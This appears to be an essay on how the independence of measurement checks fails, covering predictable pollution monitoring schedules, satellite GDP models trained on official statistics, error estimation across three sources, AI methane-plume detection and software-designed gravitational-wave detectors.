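Many particle pollution monitors in the United States run only one day in six. For each sample, someone must collect a filter and send it to a laboratory. A 1993 estimate put the yearly cost at about $21,000 for a monitor on this schedule and $41,000 for one that runs daily. State and local governments operate the monitors, and the EPA uses the results to decide which counties violate national standards. The EPA publishes each year's sampling dates in advance.

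In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used a NASA satellite, which records how much sunlight particles in the air block, to measure pollution on the days when the monitors were off. His data covered 1,193 monitoring sites from 2001 to 2013. The monitors ran every sixth day, and because six and seven have no common factor, monitored days fell equally often on every day of the week. Commuting and weekends therefore can't explain a difference between monitored and unmonitored days, and neither can weather, which has no six-day cycle.

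Particle pollution was 1.6 per cent higher on unmonitored days, about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends. The gap was over 7 per cent after a month in which a county's pollution exceeded the level of the annual standard, and close to zero when recent pollution had been far below it.

Several comparisons support the view that the schedule caused the gap. Zou found no gap around monitors that ran every day. He also found none around more than 800 monitors of other hazardous pollutants, which mostly followed the same six-day calendar but had no legal standard attached. At 490 sites where the authorities retired a monitor, a gap of about 2.1 per cent closed afterwards because pollution rose on the days that used to be monitored and changed little on the others. This suggests that polluters had been cutting back on monitored days without making up for it later.

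As with the pre-arranged audits in Gujarat, the readings could be accurate but unrepresentative, so better instruments on the same schedule would not help. The average effect is small, but it can matter near a legal limit. Suppose a county's true average is 15.1 micrograms per cubic metre, just above the annual limit of 15 at the time. If ground-level pollution is 1.6 per cent higher on the five unmonitored days in every six than on the monitored day, the monitor will record an average of 14.9 and the county will pass.

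It is less clear who cut back. *Disguised Pollution*, a study of American polluters, points out that emission controls have running costs such as electricity. A factory can therefore save money by using them only when it matters. But the EPA judges whole counties, so a single factory gains little by cleaning up alone. Zou found that areas with many wood-products plants were especially likely to have large gaps. These plants typically use only about 60 per cent of their capacity, which makes it easier to shift production between days.

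Local governments may have helped to coordinate the reductions. When they expect bad air, they issue public warnings and ask people to drive less and save energy. They were 10 per cent more likely to issue a warning on a monitored day, which shows that some officials took the monitoring schedule into account. The increase amounts to only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings in the data, so warnings can't explain much of the gap.

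Choosing the monitoring days at random might not solve the problem, because someone still has to know when to visit the monitor, and Zou doubts that local agencies would keep the dates from polluters. More frequent monitoring seems to work better. At sites that ran one day in three, the gap was under 0.3 per cent and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Continuous automatic monitors would leave no unmonitored days, but at the rate of replacement when Zou wrote, the fine-particle network would not be fully continuous until 2035.

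### Monitors that stop before a bad day

Continuous monitors can still go offline. In September 2013, officials closed two of the three lanes leading from Fort Lee, New Jersey, to the George Washington Bridge for political revenge, causing five days of traffic jams. A state-run pollution monitor on a firehouse in nearby Jersey City recorded nothing for 13 days around that time. The EPA blamed an equipment malfunction. The monitor had stopped three days before the lanes closed, which is consistent with a breakdown, but someone who knew of the plan could also have shut it off deliberately.

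In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) looked for a pattern in the monitor's other gaps. They used local pollution warnings instead of satellite data, because authorities issue warnings when they expect bad air. The monitor normally collected data on 88 per cent of days. Across 21 warnings between 2007 and 2014, that share fell by about 29 percentage points on the day of the warning and the day before.

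The rules let a state benefit from such gaps. A monitor can typically miss up to a quarter of its required readings, and the EPA leaves the missing days out of the average. If those days are the most polluted, the average comes out too low.

Mu and colleagues tested 1,359 monitors across the country by comparing the gaps around real warnings with those around randomly chosen dates. About 12 per cent of the monitors, roughly 160, had a pattern that chance would produce less than one time in twenty. Chance alone would produce about 68 such monitors. The excess came from monitors that stopped around warnings, not from ones that ran more reliably. Monitors in counties that had violated the standards were more likely to be among the 160. In the Phoenix area, 23 of the 86 monitors tested were in this group, while some other large cities had very few.

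The monitors tended to miss the peak of a pollution episode. EPA officials told the researchers that local agencies might be taking monitors offline for maintenance to prepare for the episode, but that would be reasonable only if the monitors were running again when the pollution arrived.

Mu and colleagues suggest that regulators estimate the missing values from nearby monitors. When they did this for fine particles, estimated pollution at the suspicious monitors was above the level of the annual standard on about 23 per cent of the missing days. The method could fill only 39 per cent of gaps, because many monitors have no close neighbour. In the version published in May 2026, they also assess remote sensing as a remedy.

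American power stations already face a stricter rule under the EPA's Acid Rain Program. If a station's sulphur dioxide monitor records less than 90 per cent of hours, the regulator fills the gap with the highest value from the previous 720 hours. Owners have a reason to keep their monitors running, because switching one off makes the station look worse.

### The limits of satellite pollution data

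A satellite measures all the pollution between itself and the ground, while a monitor samples the air that people breathe. Smoke that drifts high over a city can raise the satellite reading without affecting the monitor. The satellite Zou used passes over only once a day, at about 10.30 in the morning, whereas most ground monitors average over 24 hours. The satellite therefore misses what factories release at night, and Zou cites studies that found emissions increasing after sunset.

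Cloud removes some days from the satellite record, which can bias a comparison if cloudy days are also unusually clean or dirty. Karplus and colleagues corrected for the number of missing satellite readings, and their estimates stayed the same without this correction.

These faults matter less when researchers compare changes than when they compare levels. High-altitude smoke makes the air over an American city harder to measure, but there is no reason for it to vary with the EPA's monitoring schedule. Zou could therefore detect a difference of 1.6 per cent by averaging over 13 years and more than a thousand sites. The same data could not show whether a particular monitor gave a false reading on a given day.

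Satellites also lack the detail to check most individual polluters. Each reading in Zou's data covers a square 10 kilometres across, and only 16 per cent of the Chinese power stations that Karplus and colleagues studied were isolated enough for their comparison.

Some finer maps of air pollution are not independent of the ground monitors. Fisman and colleagues chose not to use one detailed Chinese dataset because its makers had used machine learning to combine satellite observations with ground-station readings. If a city blocks its samplers with gauze, a map made this way could also understate the pollution.

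## Image-reading models trained on official figures

Many models that estimate GDP or income from satellite images are trained on official statistics, so they can have the same weakness as pollution maps trained on ground monitors. If such a model's estimates match a government's GDP figures, the model may simply have learned to reproduce them.

### From surveyed villages to a whole country

Household surveys are expensive and patchy. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Poverty Mapping* that a yearly survey of one country typically costs $1.5 to $2 million. In 2015 the World Bank judged censuses and surveys inadequate for monitoring poverty in more than a third of low- and middle-income countries.

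Machine learning can estimate income or wealth in some places that nobody has surveyed. Researchers take places whose income or wealth they know, pair each with a satellite image, and adjust a neural network until its outputs come close to the known values. They then run the network on images of the unsurveyed places.

Neal Jean and colleagues made this approach widely known with *Combining Satellite Imagery and Machine Learning to Predict Poverty*, published in *Science* in 2016. Surveys cover too few villages to train a large network from scratch, so the team first trained one to predict a place's brightness at night from its daytime satellite image. They then predicted the survey results from the visual features the network had learned.

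Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud (2025), in *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data*, trained a network on satellite images of survey sites in 30 African countries. The network predicted a 0-to-100 wealth index that reflects what households own. At sites held back from training, its predictions accounted for about 75 per cent of the variation in wealth.

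### What a model learns from a false figure

Training fits a model's predictions to the reported figures, whether or not those figures are true. Suppose two countries look the same in satellite images and each has a true GDP of 100, but one reports 100 and the other 130. A model that uses only the images must predict the same GDP for both, and 115 minimises the squared error. The honest country then seems to under-report by 15, while the other seems to exaggerate by 15, half the true amount.

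If the researchers add each country's coordinates to the inputs, the model can predict 100 for one country and 130 for the other. Its predictions then match the official figures exactly, so they can't reveal the exaggeration. A researcher who chooses between the two models by their fit to official GDP will choose the one with coordinates.

The second model could still detect a change, because the honest government's reports would move away from the predictions if it began to exaggerate after the training period. Clark and colleagues' test of China's growth after 2012 had the same limit.

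### ReGNL and the fifty states

In *ReGNL* (2022), Musthyala, Kargupta and colleagues built a neural network that predicts a region's GDP from its night lights and coordinates. They cite Martinez's finding that authoritarian governments inflate their growth figures, and suggest that methods like theirs could be used to scrutinise those figures.

The researchers trained the main version of the network on the official quarterly GDP of the 50 American states from 2014 to 2018, about 1,000 examples. The figures came from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, a federal agency. They then compared the network's predictions for 2019 and 2020 with official GDP. Few people doubt the American figures, but this test can only show that the network reproduces official GDP, not that it would detect a false figure.

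The test also provides little evidence about the lights. With lights alone, the predictions for 2019 were wrong by 62 per cent on average, with larger economies weighted more heavily. Adding each state's latitude and longitude cut the error to 7 per cent. Musthyala and colleagues take this as a sign that geography matters to an economy. But every state has its own coordinates, so the network could also have used them to identify the state and reproduce its usual GDP.

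If a state's GDP grew by 2.5 per cent a year, its average for 2014 to 2018 would be about 7 per cent below its 2019 figure. The network's error is about the same size, so at that growth rate a list of state averages would be about as accurate as the network, without using satellite images. Musthyala and colleagues compared lights alone with lights plus coordinates, but did not test coordinates alone.

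Their main evidence for the lights comes from the second quarter of 2020, when the pandemic cut American output. The network's error stayed at 7 per cent, while a standard forecast from past GDP was wrong by 15 per cent. However, a list of old averages would also have done well that quarter, because its figures were already too low and the slump brought GDP down towards them.

The coordinates make the network hard to use abroad. A network trained only on American locations has no basis for interpreting a location in Belarus, so researchers would have to train it on Belarusian GDP too, the figure they want to check. Musthyala and colleagues trained a second version on official data from China, India, Spain and Germany. They tested it only on Germany, where its error was about 19 per cent. If China's provincial figures were inflated, this version learned from them, so its agreement with them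 would not be evidence that they are accurate.

### Maps that start from the official total

Several newer models map GDP in small cells, using official figures both to train the model and to scale its estimates. In *Local GDP Estimates Around the World*, Rossi-Hansberg and Zhang (2025) trained a model on official local GDP to predict each cell's share of national GDP, or of provincial GDP in nine large countries, including China and Russia. They then multiplied that share by the official total to get the cell's GDP. If Russia doubled the reported GDP of every province, the estimate for every Russian cell would double, even if nothing had changed in the satellite images.

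Rossi-Hansberg and Zhang left China out of the training data and tested the model on cities in seven Chinese provinces. But the city figures came from Chinese statistical yearbooks, and the model's estimates were scaled to official provincial totals. The test shows that the model can divide a province's reported GDP among its cities, but it doesn't check whether the province reported that GDP correctly.

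The model also predicts GDP levels much better than GDP growth, the figure autocracies are suspected of overstating. Rossi-Hansberg and Zhang report that, in regions left out of training, it explained over 92 per cent of the variation in levels and over 62 per cent of the variation in yearly changes. Levels are easier to predict because a city produces far more than a desert every year. In Vietnam, the coarsest version of the map explained 99.6 per cent of the variation in levels, but its yearly changes fitted the official ones worse than a constant would have. Errors in the official Vietnamese figures could be partly to blame, but this comparison isn't enough to tell whether they are.

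Lee, Blankespoor and Newhouse (2026) describe a similar World Bank map in *Fine-Scale Spatial Disaggregation of Statistical Data via Graph Neural Networks*. They list regional GDP from the Chinese and Russian statistics offices among their training data, and they scale the map's cells to national accounts. They describe the results as "consistent with known aggregates". This consistency is useful for dividing up a national total, but it means the map can't be used to check that total.

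The danger is greater when other researchers treat a map's estimates as measurements. *Measuring growth and convergence at the mesoscale* (2026) takes the GDP of 8,790 urban areas from a global map based on night lights. Anyone using such a series to test official growth figures would first have to find out which official figures went into the map.

Machine learning compromises a check's independence less when the model estimates night light than when it estimates GDP. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Social Media Can Suppress or Fuel Misinformation at Its Source*, compared the reported GDP of 292 Chinese cities with a night-light series that other researchers had built with a neural network. They estimated that cities overstated their growth by 2.3 percentage points on average between 2011 and 2019. A second estimate, which used China's national GDP as a benchmark, gave the same result.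 It measures exaggeration relative to the national figure, so it can't show whether that figure is itself too high.

### Trusted countries or household surveys

One remedy is to train a model only on countries with trustworthy statistics and apply it to the others. Martinez's regression relied on the freest countries in a similar way. This approach assumes that the same scene indicates the same output in every country, or at least that researchers can correct for the differences.

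Rossi-Hansberg and Zhang left developing countries out of the training data and found that the model still predicted those countries' local GDP well. This is encouraging evidence that the model can estimate how GDP is divided within a country. But the researchers judged the predictions against official data, and the national totals were still the governments' own figures.

Otomo (2026), in *Correlation Between Nighttime Light and Various Statistical Indicators in Japan*, compared the night-time brightness of Japanese municipalities with government statistics that are generally considered accurate. Brightness accounted for 80 to 88 per cent of the variation in the density of shops, restaurants and offices, but only 14 per cent in average household income. Some of this difference is unsurprising, because crowded places are bright whether or not their residents are rich. Still, a model trained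 in a country where richer places are brighter would misjudge the wealth of many Japanese towns.

Household surveys don't rely on official GDP. Interviewers ask families what they own, so a finance ministry can't inflate the answers by changing the national accounts. These answers are reliable only if families are truthful and the government hasn't steered interviewers towards prosperous villages. Because the surveys measure possessions rather than output, a map based on them could cast doubt on a reported boom that left households no better off, but it couldn't supply the correct growth rate.

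The surveys also have to continue, because a model trained on old ones will miss families growing richer if their villages look the same from above. The main source for Africa is the Demographic and Health Surveys, which the American aid agency USAID coordinated. Pettersson and colleagues consider new rounds unlikely after the cuts to the agency's funding.

A new survey can also correct an existing map. Suppose a map puts a country's average wealth at 40, and a survey of randomly chosen villages shows that the map is 5 points too high on average in those villages. Subtracting the error gives a corrected average of 35. This method, called prediction-powered inference, needs true values for the surveyed places. If researchers used inflated official figures instead, the correction would reintroduce the inflation.

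### Shrinkage towards the average

Even models trained on accurate surveys tend to predict values too close to the average. Suppose an image suggests a wealth score of 80, but the training data contain one place at 80 and thousands of similar-looking places at 70. A prediction nearer 70 is less likely to be far off. *Using Satellite Imagery and Machine Learning to Estimate the Livelihood Impact* (2021) reports this pattern, with predicted wealth too high for poor places and too low for rich ones.

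In Pettersson and colleagues' African data, predicted wealth rose by only 0.79 points for each extra point of surveyed wealth. If a model of GDP growth had the same slope and average growth were 3 per cent, a country that really grew by 10 per cent would get a prediction of

3 + 0.79 × (10 − 3) = 8.5 per cent

If a country's output grew by 10 per cent, the model would then predict 8.5, and an honest report would look exaggerated by 1.5 points. If output fell by 4 per cent, the model would predict −2.5, and an honest report would seem to overstate the decline by 1.5 points. Shrinkage therefore makes fast-growing countries look dishonest even when the training data contain no false figures.

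Researchers can partly correct a model's tendency to understate differences. They write the prediction as P = kY + m, where Y is the true value, estimate k and m in places held back from training, and then use (P − m)/k to restore the scale. In simulations by Pettersson and colleagues, uncorrected predictions recovered only about 54 per cent of the differences between groups, while corrected predictions recovered nearly all of them.

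Results on real data were more mixed. For regional averages, a more flexible correction raised the slope from 0.83 to 0.90. A training method that penalises errors within each fifth of the wealth range brought the slope for individual survey sites to 0.99, but the predictions explained less of the variation, between 67 and 70 per cent. Any such correction assumes that the shrinkage is the same where researchers can't measure it as where they can. It also restores the scale of the training data, so if those data are 30 per cent too high, the corrected predictions will be too.

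### The three-source test

With three sources, researchers can estimate each one's error without knowing the truth. Weather scientists call the method triple collocation. Write the sources as

X1 = T + e1, X2 = T + e2, X3 = T + e3

As with two measurements, subtraction removes the true value, T. If the errors are independent, the differences X1 − X2 and X1 − X3 have only e1 in common. Their covariance, which measures how far they rise and fall together, is then the variance of e1:

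error variance of source 1 = Cov(X1 − X2, X1 − X3)

The same formula with the numbers swapped gives the other two. If every source has an error variance of 4, the test correctly returns 4 for each.

Now suppose that sources 2 and 3 share a model, so that their errors have a covariance of 3. The covariance in the formula becomes

Var(e1) − Cov(e1, e3) − Cov(e1, e2) + Cov(e2, e3) = 4 − 0 − 0 + 3 = 7

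For source 2, the shared error is subtracted instead, which gives 4 − 3 = 1, and source 3 gets the same result.

| Source | True error variance | Result if all errors are independent | Result if sources 2 and 3 share errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, independent | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

The three sources are equally accurate, but the independent one, source 1, now looks seven times worse than the others. An analyst who used these results to average the sources, giving less weight to those that seem noisier, would give source 1 about 7 per cent of the weight. The best weights, which allow for the error the other two share, would give it 47 per cent. The same could happen to tax records if someone compared them with official GDP and a lights model trained on official GDP.

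Vandal, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling deep optical flow stereo methods to retrieve dense three-dimensional wind fields*, encountered this problem when they applied the test to wind measurements. One candidate source was a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines many observations. It already included data from the other two sources and appeared almost free of error, so they excluded it.

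Vandal and colleagues trained their own model on weather balloon data, which also served as one of the three sources. They held back two months of the data for validation, so those readings were not used in training. But holding data back does not remove a fault common to all the balloon data. For example, they assigned each reading to the launch site, although a balloon can drift more than 50 kilometres as it rises.

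An error that all three sources share cancels out of every difference between them, so the test can't detect it. Finding such an error takes a separate comparison with a traceable reference, as *SimpleClock* (2026) points out in applying the same method to satellite-controlled clocks for astronomy, but no such reference exists for GDP.

### Models built on the same image features

Two models can share errors even if researchers trained them on different figures. MOSAIKS, for example, turns each daytime satellite image into a fixed list of numbers that describe its patterns. *A Generalizable and Accessible Approach to Machine Learning with Global Satellite Imagery* (2020) uses the same list to predict seven quantities: forest cover, elevation, population density, night lights, income, road length and house prices. According to *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform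 Sampling* (2025), the list has 8,912 entries for each square kilometre, and the values treated as true for two of the seven quantities also came from satellites.

If haze distorts those numbers for one square, it can distort the predictions of both income and house prices. Agreement between the two predictions is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between an income survey and a register of house sales. *Regression coefficient estimation from remote sensing maps* (2024) reports that the predictions explain between 45 and 91 per cent of the variation, depending on the quantity. Those scores describe each prediction separately and don't show how strongly their errors are correlated.

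Differences between urban and rural areas are a likely source of shared error between models. *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps* (2023) found that the maps' accuracy differs between urban and rural areas, and compared predictions of wealth with simple predictions of whether a place was urban. If two models mainly recognise towns, both will overestimate the wealth of a slum and underestimate that of a prosperous farming village. Recalibrating urban and rural places separately reduced the bias within each group.

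Where an accurate survey exists, researchers could measure shared error directly by subtracting the survey result from each model's prediction and checking whether the differences are correlated. Any error in the survey would enter every difference and make even independent models seem to share errors.

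## AI that detects plumes, points satellites and designs instruments

Researchers can train a methane-plume detection model on images that people have checked or on simulated plumes, then test it on gas released at a known rate. Unlike many GDP models, it doesn't have to learn from official figures. The companies being checked have no say in this, but the measurement now depends on the model's errors and on whether anyone looks for them. AI also chooses what some satellites photograph, and physicists have used it to design detectors.

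### Plumes in a year of satellite data

The instrument TROPOMI maps methane worldwide every day, making millions of observations, too many for people to inspect. *Automated detection and monitoring of methane super-emitters using satellite data* (Schuit, Maasakkers and colleagues, 2023) describes a two-step automated search for plumes. A neural network, trained on 828 scenes with plumes and 2,242 without, first picks out plume shapes. Changes in ground brightness can produce the same shapes in the data without any extra methane, so a second program compares each candidate with other information, such as surface brightness and wind direction.

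The researchers ran both programs on the data for 2021, which took about three hours on a single processor core. The network picked out 26,444 of 794,395 scenes, and the second program kept 10,430 of those. Removing duplicates left 4,869, and people inspected all of them. They confirmed 2,974 as plumes and marked another 745 as possible plumes.

Schuit and colleagues withheld each scene's location from the programs. With coordinates, a model could learn to associate Turkmenistan with plumes, much as the GDP network in the previous section could have used coordinates to identify American states. These programs had no coordinates, so the clustering of many detections around known large sources is good evidence that the programs are accurate.

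### How MARS-S2L learned to find leaks

TROPOMI's pixels are several kilometres wide, so it can rarely show which facility is leaking. The United Nations' Methane Alert and Response System (MARS) also uses satellites with finer detail. One of its models, MARS-S2L, searches images of land from the European Sentinel-2 and American Landsat satellites. Together, these satellites cover the world about every two days, in pixels 20 to 30 metres wide. But they record only a few broad bands of wavelengths, which makes methane hard to detect.

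*Artificial intelligence for methane detection* (Mateo-Garcia, Allen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the UN's methane observatory built its detection model, MARS-S2L. Seven analysts labelled 87,929 images by hand, taking up to five minutes over each, and found 5,534 plumes at 1,315 sites. Because real plumes are rare, about half of those used in training were simulated. Software took the measured shape of a real plume and calculated how it would look at another site. MARS-S2L takes each new image, along with wind data and a recent cloud-free image of the same place, and estimates the probability that each pixel contains methane.

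The researchers kept all the images from 2024 for testing. MARS-S2L detected 79 per cent of the plumes and raised a false alarm on 8 per cent of the images without a plume. At 697 sites that were not in the training data, it detected 78 per cent, with the same rate of false alarms, so it had not simply memorised places that leak. Most of the test sites were in deserts or other dry regions. The data contain few confirmed plumes from Russia or China, partly because of cloud and snow, so the model's performance there is much less certain.

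On images from two controlled release tests, the model detected every release above 3 tonnes an hour and five of the 13 between 0.75 and 2 tonnes. It raised no false alarms. Mateo-Garcia and colleagues estimate that these satellites have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a leak once it reaches 2.2 to 2.5 tonnes an hour. That is more than 20 times the American threshold for a super-emitter, so a site with no alerts may still be leaking heavily.

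### Why most alerts are false

A false-alarm rate of 8 per cent sounds low, but nearly all images contain no plume. Take 1,000 scenes, 10 of which contain one, and a model that detects 80 per cent of plumes and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of the other scenes. The result is

true alerts = 0.80 × 10 = 8

false alerts = 0.05 × 990 = 49.5, or about 50

Only 8 of the 58 alerts, or 14 per cent, are real. Plumes were more common in the 2024 test images, at about 4 per cent, because the researchers had chosen sites likely to leak. The table uses the published rates to estimate how many alerts each method would give on those 43,529 images. The older method flags an image when the wavelengths that methane absorbs are fainter than a fixed limit.

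| Method | True alerts | False alerts | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older method, fixed limit | 1,430 | 28,800 | 5% |
| MARS-S2L, usual threshold | 1,430 | 3,300 | 30% |
| MARS-S2L, strict threshold | 1,050 | 400 | About 70% |

The strict threshold removes most of the false alerts but also about 380 real plumes. *AI for operational methane emitter monitoring from space* (2024), which describes an earlier version of the model, reported a similar problem. At a false-alarm rate of 9 per cent, 37 per cent of that version's alerts were real.

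Waiting for a second alert from the same site can reduce false alerts. If the 10 plumes in the first example come from continuous leaks and the errors on different days are unrelated, requiring two alerts in a row would identify about six real leaks and two or three false ones. But a false alarm caused by the ground can recur in every image, and waiting would miss short leaks, so someone still has to check the alerts.

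### What the analysts check and what they miss

Every morning the system processes new images of more than 3,800 sites, about 50,000 images a month. Analysts review the detections, partly by checking whether the plume follows the wind or merely matches a feature on the ground. They also have to work out who owns the facility, because no complete and current global list of owners exists. A different analyst then confirms each plume before the UN notifies the government and the operator.

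Between January 2024 and February 2026, these notifications covered 2,776 detections from 458 oil and gas sources in 25 countries. One source, a gas disposal site at Hassi Messaoud in Algeria, had been leaking since at least 1999. The UN sent several notifications about it from June 2024, and the leak stopped that October. Baker's *UN satellite programme curbs more than 40 methane ‘super-emitters’ since 2023* reports that MARS as a whole has helped to stop 41 large sources. The 12 per cent response rate in 2025 was low, but up from 1 per cent a year earlier, according to Down To Earth's *Plug the leaks*.

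Human analysts could not handle this volume alone. Without the model, they would have had to look through 22 times as many test images to find 500 plumes. Mateo-Garcia and colleagues say the model lets a team of five do work that would otherwise need dozens of people.

The analysts' review removes false alarms, but it does little to find plumes that the model missed. *AI for operational methane emitter monitoring from space* explains that analysts check only images that the model gives a high probability of containing a plume, so nobody can calculate the miss rate from daily operations. At one Argentine site, MARS-S2L missed a weak plume four days before it detected a stronger one. The problem could also grow, because the observatory often retrains the model on new data. If most new labels come from images that the model flagged, the training data will continue to lack the kinds of plume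 it misses.

The observatory could estimate the number of missed plumes by checking a random sample of low-scoring images. Suppose 45,000 images in a month score below the threshold, and analysts check 900 of them and find nine plumes. That 1 per cent rate implies about 450 missed plumes, give or take 150. Analysts should see these images without the model's score, since a low score could influence their judgement.

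Analysts labelled the test images by eye, so a plume too faint for them to see counted as no plume. The model's detection rate of 79 per cent therefore covers only the plumes that people could find. Controlled releases avoid this problem because a meter records how much gas is flowing, whether or not anyone can see it in the image.

Independent measurement matters more as models outperform the people who label their data. *A new deep learning model maps global methane emissions from space* (Batchu, 2026) reports that a model from Google and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) detects 50 per cent more plumes than human experts. The researchers trained it on 3.6 million simulated plumes, so it isn't limited to the kinds that people had already noticed. But if human labels were the standard, every extra plume would count as a false alarm. Only a metered gas release or a second instrument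 can show whether the extra plumes are real. In the Stanford release test published in October 2026, automated detection did worse than human analysts, so each model needs its own test.

Oil companies do not control MARS-S2L, but they can study it. The observatory has published the model and its training data so that outsiders can check its work. An operator could also use them to find out which conditions hide a leak, much as the published driving cycle helped Volkswagen. The observatory also has ties to the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), which owns MethaneSAT. One of the paper's authors is affiliated with both EDF and a Spanish university, and MethaneSAT's developers helped build the software analysts use to view the plumes. If the observatory and MethaneSAT reach the same conclusion about a site, their agreement is therefore slightly weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected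 groups.

### Satellites that choose what to record

MARS-S2L analyses images that have already reached the ground, and analysts can go back to them. Some satellites now carry AI that acts before anyone on Earth has seen the data. JPL's *How NASA Is Testing AI to Make Earth-Observing Satellites Smarter* (2025) describes a July 2025 test on CogniSAT-6, a briefcase-sized satellite. The satellite tilted its camera forward to look about 500 kilometres ahead, and onboard software checked the picture for cloud. If the view was clear, the satellite photographed the ground as it passed over. Otherwise it cancelled the image. The process took 60 to 90 seconds, with no human involvement.

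This can prevent a lot of wasted effort, since cloud blocks the view of such satellites up to two-thirds of the time. JPL plans to use the same method to look for storms, wildfires and volcanic eruptions. The method could also make inspections harder to predict. A company can calculate when a satellite will pass over its plant, but not where the camera will point if software decides that a minute beforehand.

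The European Space Agency's (ESA) small satellite Φsat-2 discards cloudy images on board. According to ESA's *Φsat-2 begins science phase for AI Earth images* (2025), the original plan was to send down only the results of the AI's analysis. During testing, the team decided to release the underlying images as well, because developers could use them to train and improve their software. ESA also plans to store the raw data that the satellite sends down, though this can't recover discarded images.

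A NASA instrument first detected a leak in Yemen in August 2022. Analysts then searched the Sentinel-2 and Landsat archives and found 130 plumes from the same site, the earliest from January of that year. If those satellites had kept only the images that software flagged as interesting at the time, evidence of the earlier plumes might have been lost. Researchers also could not have rerun the search with a better model or checked whether the first model had been wrong.

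Discarding images can also bias the ones that remain. Suppose a plant gives off thick white smoke whenever it pollutes heavily, which it does on 20 days out of 100. A cloud filter mistakes the smoke for cloud on half of those days and wrongly discards a tenth of the other images. It keeps 10 images of heavy pollution and 72 of normal operation, so the plant seems to pollute heavily 12 per cent of the time instead of 20. This has the same effect as American pollution monitors stopping before a bad day, although here nobody intended it.

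Whoever sets the filter therefore has some control over the evidence. ESA's *AI for cloud detection* says that the thresholds on Φsat-2 can easily be changed on request. That is useful for researchers with different needs, but outsiders need to know which threshold applied on which day to interpret the images.

Choosing targets creates a similar bias, because a satellite that looks where it expects leaks will find more of them than a random search would. Researchers can correct for this if they know the chance that the satellite had of photographing each site. Suppose it passes over 100 sites. It always photographs the 10 that its software considers most likely to leak, and it photographs one in ten of the others at random, which makes nine. It finds leaks at six of the 10 and one of the nine. Leaks appear in seven of the 19 images, or 37 per cent. But the one leak in the second group stands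 for ten, because the satellite photographed only a tenth of those sites. The estimate for all 100 sites is

6 / 1 + 1 / 0.1 = 16 leaks

or 16 per cent. It is a rough estimate, since so much depends on a single image, but it isn't biased towards the sites that the software preferred. If the satellite never photographed the other 90 sites, no calculation could fill the gap.

The safest policy is to send down and keep all the raw data. If storage or radio capacity is too limited, the satellite can keep a random sample of the images it would otherwise discard, and a record of every decision and the software version that made it. Keeping this data will matter even more if satellites begin to detect methane on board, which is the aim of *Methane Detection On Board Satellites from Unorthorectified Imagery* (2026). If a satellite sent down only its alerts, nobody on the ground could count the plumes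 it had missed.

### Detectors designed by software

Gravitational waves are ripples in space produced by events such as the collision of two black holes. The American observatory LIGO detects them with laser beams along two arms, each four kilometres long. A passing wave changes the length of an arm by less than the width of a proton. Physicists spent decades refining the layout of its mirrors and lasers.

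Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023), in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, used a computer to search for better detector layouts. They began with a grid of lasers, mirrors and beam splitters, which divide a beam in two. The software could adjust the properties of each part and the distances between them. Making a mirror fully transparent has the same effect as removing it, so a single grid can represent a vast number of layouts. A simulator calculated how faint a wave each layout could detect, and an optimiser kept changing the settings to improve the result. Another program then removed parts that made no difference.

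After about 1.5 million hours of processor time, the search produced 50 designs that outperformed a planned LIGO upgrade in simulation, even after the researchers had tuned that upgrade for the same task. The best design for studying the aftermath of neutron-star collisions was on average 4.1 times as sensitive, so it could detect the same event 4.1 times as far away and in a volume of space about 69 (4.1³) times as large.

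The designs were hard to understand. Rana Adhikari told Quanta Magazine that if his students had shown him one, he would have called it ridiculous (*AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*). His team took months to work out that the design used an extra three-kilometre ring to circulate the light, probably exploiting a noise-reduction theory that Russian physicists had developed decades earlier. *AI finds new ways to observe the most extreme events*, from the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light, accompanied the paper when it appeared in a journal in 2025 and describes many of the software's techniques as still "completely alien" to the researchers.

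The unfamiliarity of AI designs can be an advantage. Klimesch's *Computational Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* describes AI design as having "biases distinct from those of human experts". If people and software produce different layouts, the two instruments are less likely to share a design fault, so agreement between them is stronger evidence that the readings are correct.

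The main threat to independence is that the same simulator guides the search and scores the result, so anything it leaves out is missing from both. Krenn and colleagues found that some of their simplified designs would have had unacceptable thermal noise, caused by tiny random movements in the mirrors' coatings, and had to optimise them again with longer distances between the mirrors. Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design* lists other effects still missing from the model, including noise from the mirrors' suspension and from the systems that keep them aligned. It also warns that some beam splitters would have to match their specification to within about 0.1 per cent.

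The optimiser also fitted its designs to the test. The simulator calculates sensitivity at 100 separate frequencies. When the researchers used fewer, the optimiser produced designs that were extremely sensitive at those frequencies and much less useful between them, because the score measured performance only at the frequencies that the simulator checked. The result was similar to Volkswagen's engineers tuning their cars to a known test, though in this case nobody intended it.

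### Testing with hidden signals

People can validate an instrument by giving it inputs of known size, even if they don't understand its design. A kitchen scale that reads a range of certified weights correctly is a good scale, whatever is inside it. For a gravitational-wave detector, engineers could move a mirror by a known tiny distance and check whether the output changes by the right amount. They would repeat this with different distances and frequencies, and record the output when nothing has moved.

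If the designer or the software has access to the test signals in advance, the instrument can detect those signals well and all others poorly. To prevent this, someone outside the design team chooses the size, time and frequency of each signal at random and keeps the list secret. The operators report what they detected before anyone compares the two lists. Some periods should contain no signal, because otherwise an instrument that reports a detection every time would get a perfect score.

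A perfect score is stronger evidence that a detector works when the test includes more hidden signals. A detector that works at only 90 per cent of the frequencies it is meant to cover would have a 12 per cent chance (0.9²⁰) of passing all 20 tests at random frequencies. With 60 tests, the chance falls to about 0.2 per cent.

Physicists have already built one experiment designed by software. Krenn's group used a program to find a way to link the quantum states of two particles that had never interacted. The design looked nothing like the standard method, and Krenn was convinced it must be wrong. A separate mathematical analysis showed that it should work, and in December 2024 a team in China built it and confirmed the result. The published evidence for the gravitational-wave detectors still comes from simulations.

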